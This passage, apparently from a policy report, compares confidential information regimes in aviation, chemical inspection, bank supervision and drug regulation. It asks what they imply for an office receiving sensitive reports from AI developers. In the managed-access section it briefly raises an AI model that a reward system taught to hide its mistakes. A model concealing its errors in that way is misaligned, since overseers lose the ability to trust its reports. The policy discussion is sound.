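| Bank supervision | Records exemption; legal privilege preserved | Bank regulators | Up to one year in prison for revealing borrowers | About 4,300 US banks; compulsory | New York Fed leak; OCC email intrusion |

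Each regime limits what officials may do with the information, although bank regulators can use what they find to punish the bank. The American regimes exempt companies' information from public records requests. The chemical and aviation rules also reduce how much information the receiving office holds, so there is less to steal.

Severe penalties for leaks are less consistent across programs, and they don't seem to decide whether people report. DHS could promise that leakers would go to prison and still received few submissions, while NASA gets thousands of reports a month without any special penalty. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because there are far more pilots than power companies and a pilot can fill in the form in minutes. But the difference fits GAO's explanation for the slow start at DHS, which is that infrastructure owners, unlike pilots reporting to NASA, didn't know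 what the agency wanted or what they would get for it.

None of these regimes shows a government persuading companies to volunteer their most valuable secrets by promising confidentiality alone. Chemical makers accepted inspections that they had helped to design, partly to protect their exports, and each plant now has a legal duty to let inspectors in. Banks have no choice about reporting. Pilots are the clearest case of people won over by a promise of confidentiality, but NASA's promise to them came with protection from punishment.

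### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Removing names works for pilots because there are so many of them. The United States has about 800,000 licensed pilots, and picking out one would take about 20 yes-or-no facts, each halving the number of pilots left. Picking out one of five AI developers would take only three such facts, and one of ten would take four. A report that described an unreleased model, its coding ability and roughly when its training ended might identify the developer to anyone in the industry, even with all names removed.

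Anonymity could still protect a developer's employees. In a company with several thousand staff, someone who reports a concern would be reasonably hard to identify, unless only a small team could have known about it. NASA's method therefore suits reports from employees much better than reports from companies.

Training methods are also easier to take away and use than chemical processes. A rival who learns about a better catalyst may still need new equipment, permits and years of construction to use it. A better way to prepare training data might fit into two sentences, and a competitor with enough computers could try it within weeks. Covering a control panel wouldn't help if an inspector had already heard the idea in conversation. But few training methods will matter after five years, while chemical processes can stay valuable for decades, so the OPCW's five-year secrecy agreements would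 cover most of a training method's useful life.

Managed access depends on separating what inspectors need from what the company wants to hide. A chemical inspector needs to know whether a listed substance is present, and can usually learn that without the recipe for the product. Similarly, someone testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack needs the model's answers but not its architecture. This separation fails when the concern is how the model was trained. To find out whether a reward system taught a model to hide its mistakes, an inspector has to look at the reward system, which may be one of the company's most closely guarded secrets.

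AI secrets will also attract stronger attackers. Hostile states have little reason to steal a pilot's account of a missed radio call, but they would gain much from a frontier developer's files. The Russian attempt in The Hague shows that states may attack an international inspectorate. Dutch intelligence officers stopped that attempt, which no secrecy agreement or disciplinary rule would have done. Of the regimes compared here, bank supervision probably holds the files most attractive to attackers, and its defences have already failed at the OCC.

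AI testing bodies have existed only since 2023, while NASA has received pilots' reports for 50 years and federal examiners have visited banks since the 1860s. A short record doesn't prove that these bodies have weak security, but it gives developers much less evidence for judging their security. An AI office that received few reports at first would not necessarily have failed. Submissions to the DHS programme, for example, went from 19 to about 290 in 18 months.

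### Very valuable secrets that governments already hold

Supporters of reporting can reply that other companies already hand over secrets worth as much as a training method. A drug maker that wants to sell a new medicine has to tell the Food and Drug Administration exactly how it makes the medicine, including steps it has never patented. Ingredient suppliers can file their methods directly with the agency in a "drug master file", which lets them keep those methods secret from the drug makers that buy from them. Regulators have held such files for decades, and the industry has remained highly profitable despite leaks, including the theft of vaccine documents in Europe.

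This is good evidence that governments can sometimes hold such secrets safely, but weaker evidence about voluntary sharing, because a drug maker that refuses to share can't sell its drug. Drug makers also have protection that survives a leak. A patent stops a rival from selling a copy even if the rival knows the formula, and American law makes competitors wait at least five years after a new type of drug is approved before they can rely on the original maker's test data. AI developers keep most of their training methods secret instead of patenting them, so a leak could remove the only protection those methods have. Bank secrets also differ from AI developers' secrets, because most concern particular customers and loans and lose their value as the loans change.

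### What an AI office could copy

Aviation's rule against using confidential reports for enforcement would transfer easily to AI, with exceptions like the FAA's for crimes and serious accidents. The protection would be stronger if the reports went to a body that can't punish developers. NASA fills that role for pilots, and CAISI could do so for AI companies.

Chemical inspections offer the best model for handling technical secrets. A company could shield unrelated material if it found another way to answer the inspector's question, and it could keep sensitive documents on its premises. The "blinded" instrument is a simpler version of the sealed test that releases only a score. AI developers should also take part in trial inspections before the rules are final, because problems such as an overheard training method will be easier to notice at a real company than in a draft law. An industry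 that helps write the rules can weaken them, so independent testers should take part too.

The US bank examiners' one-year ban is another model for AI testers' cooling-off periods, though the AI version would have to cover competitors of the companies the testers had inspected. A rule like the one in the 1998 US chemical law would give AI developers a clear right to sue the government when its inspectors caused them a loss.

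An AI office could not give developers the anonymity that pilots have, and it would need much stronger defences against foreign states than NASA's reporting system does. It could more easily avoid the early mistakes at DHS, by telling developers exactly which information it wants and sending back warnings they can use. Congress could also leave out an expiry date like the one that has twice interrupted the 2015 Act, or at least keep protecting information that companies shared before the law lapsed.
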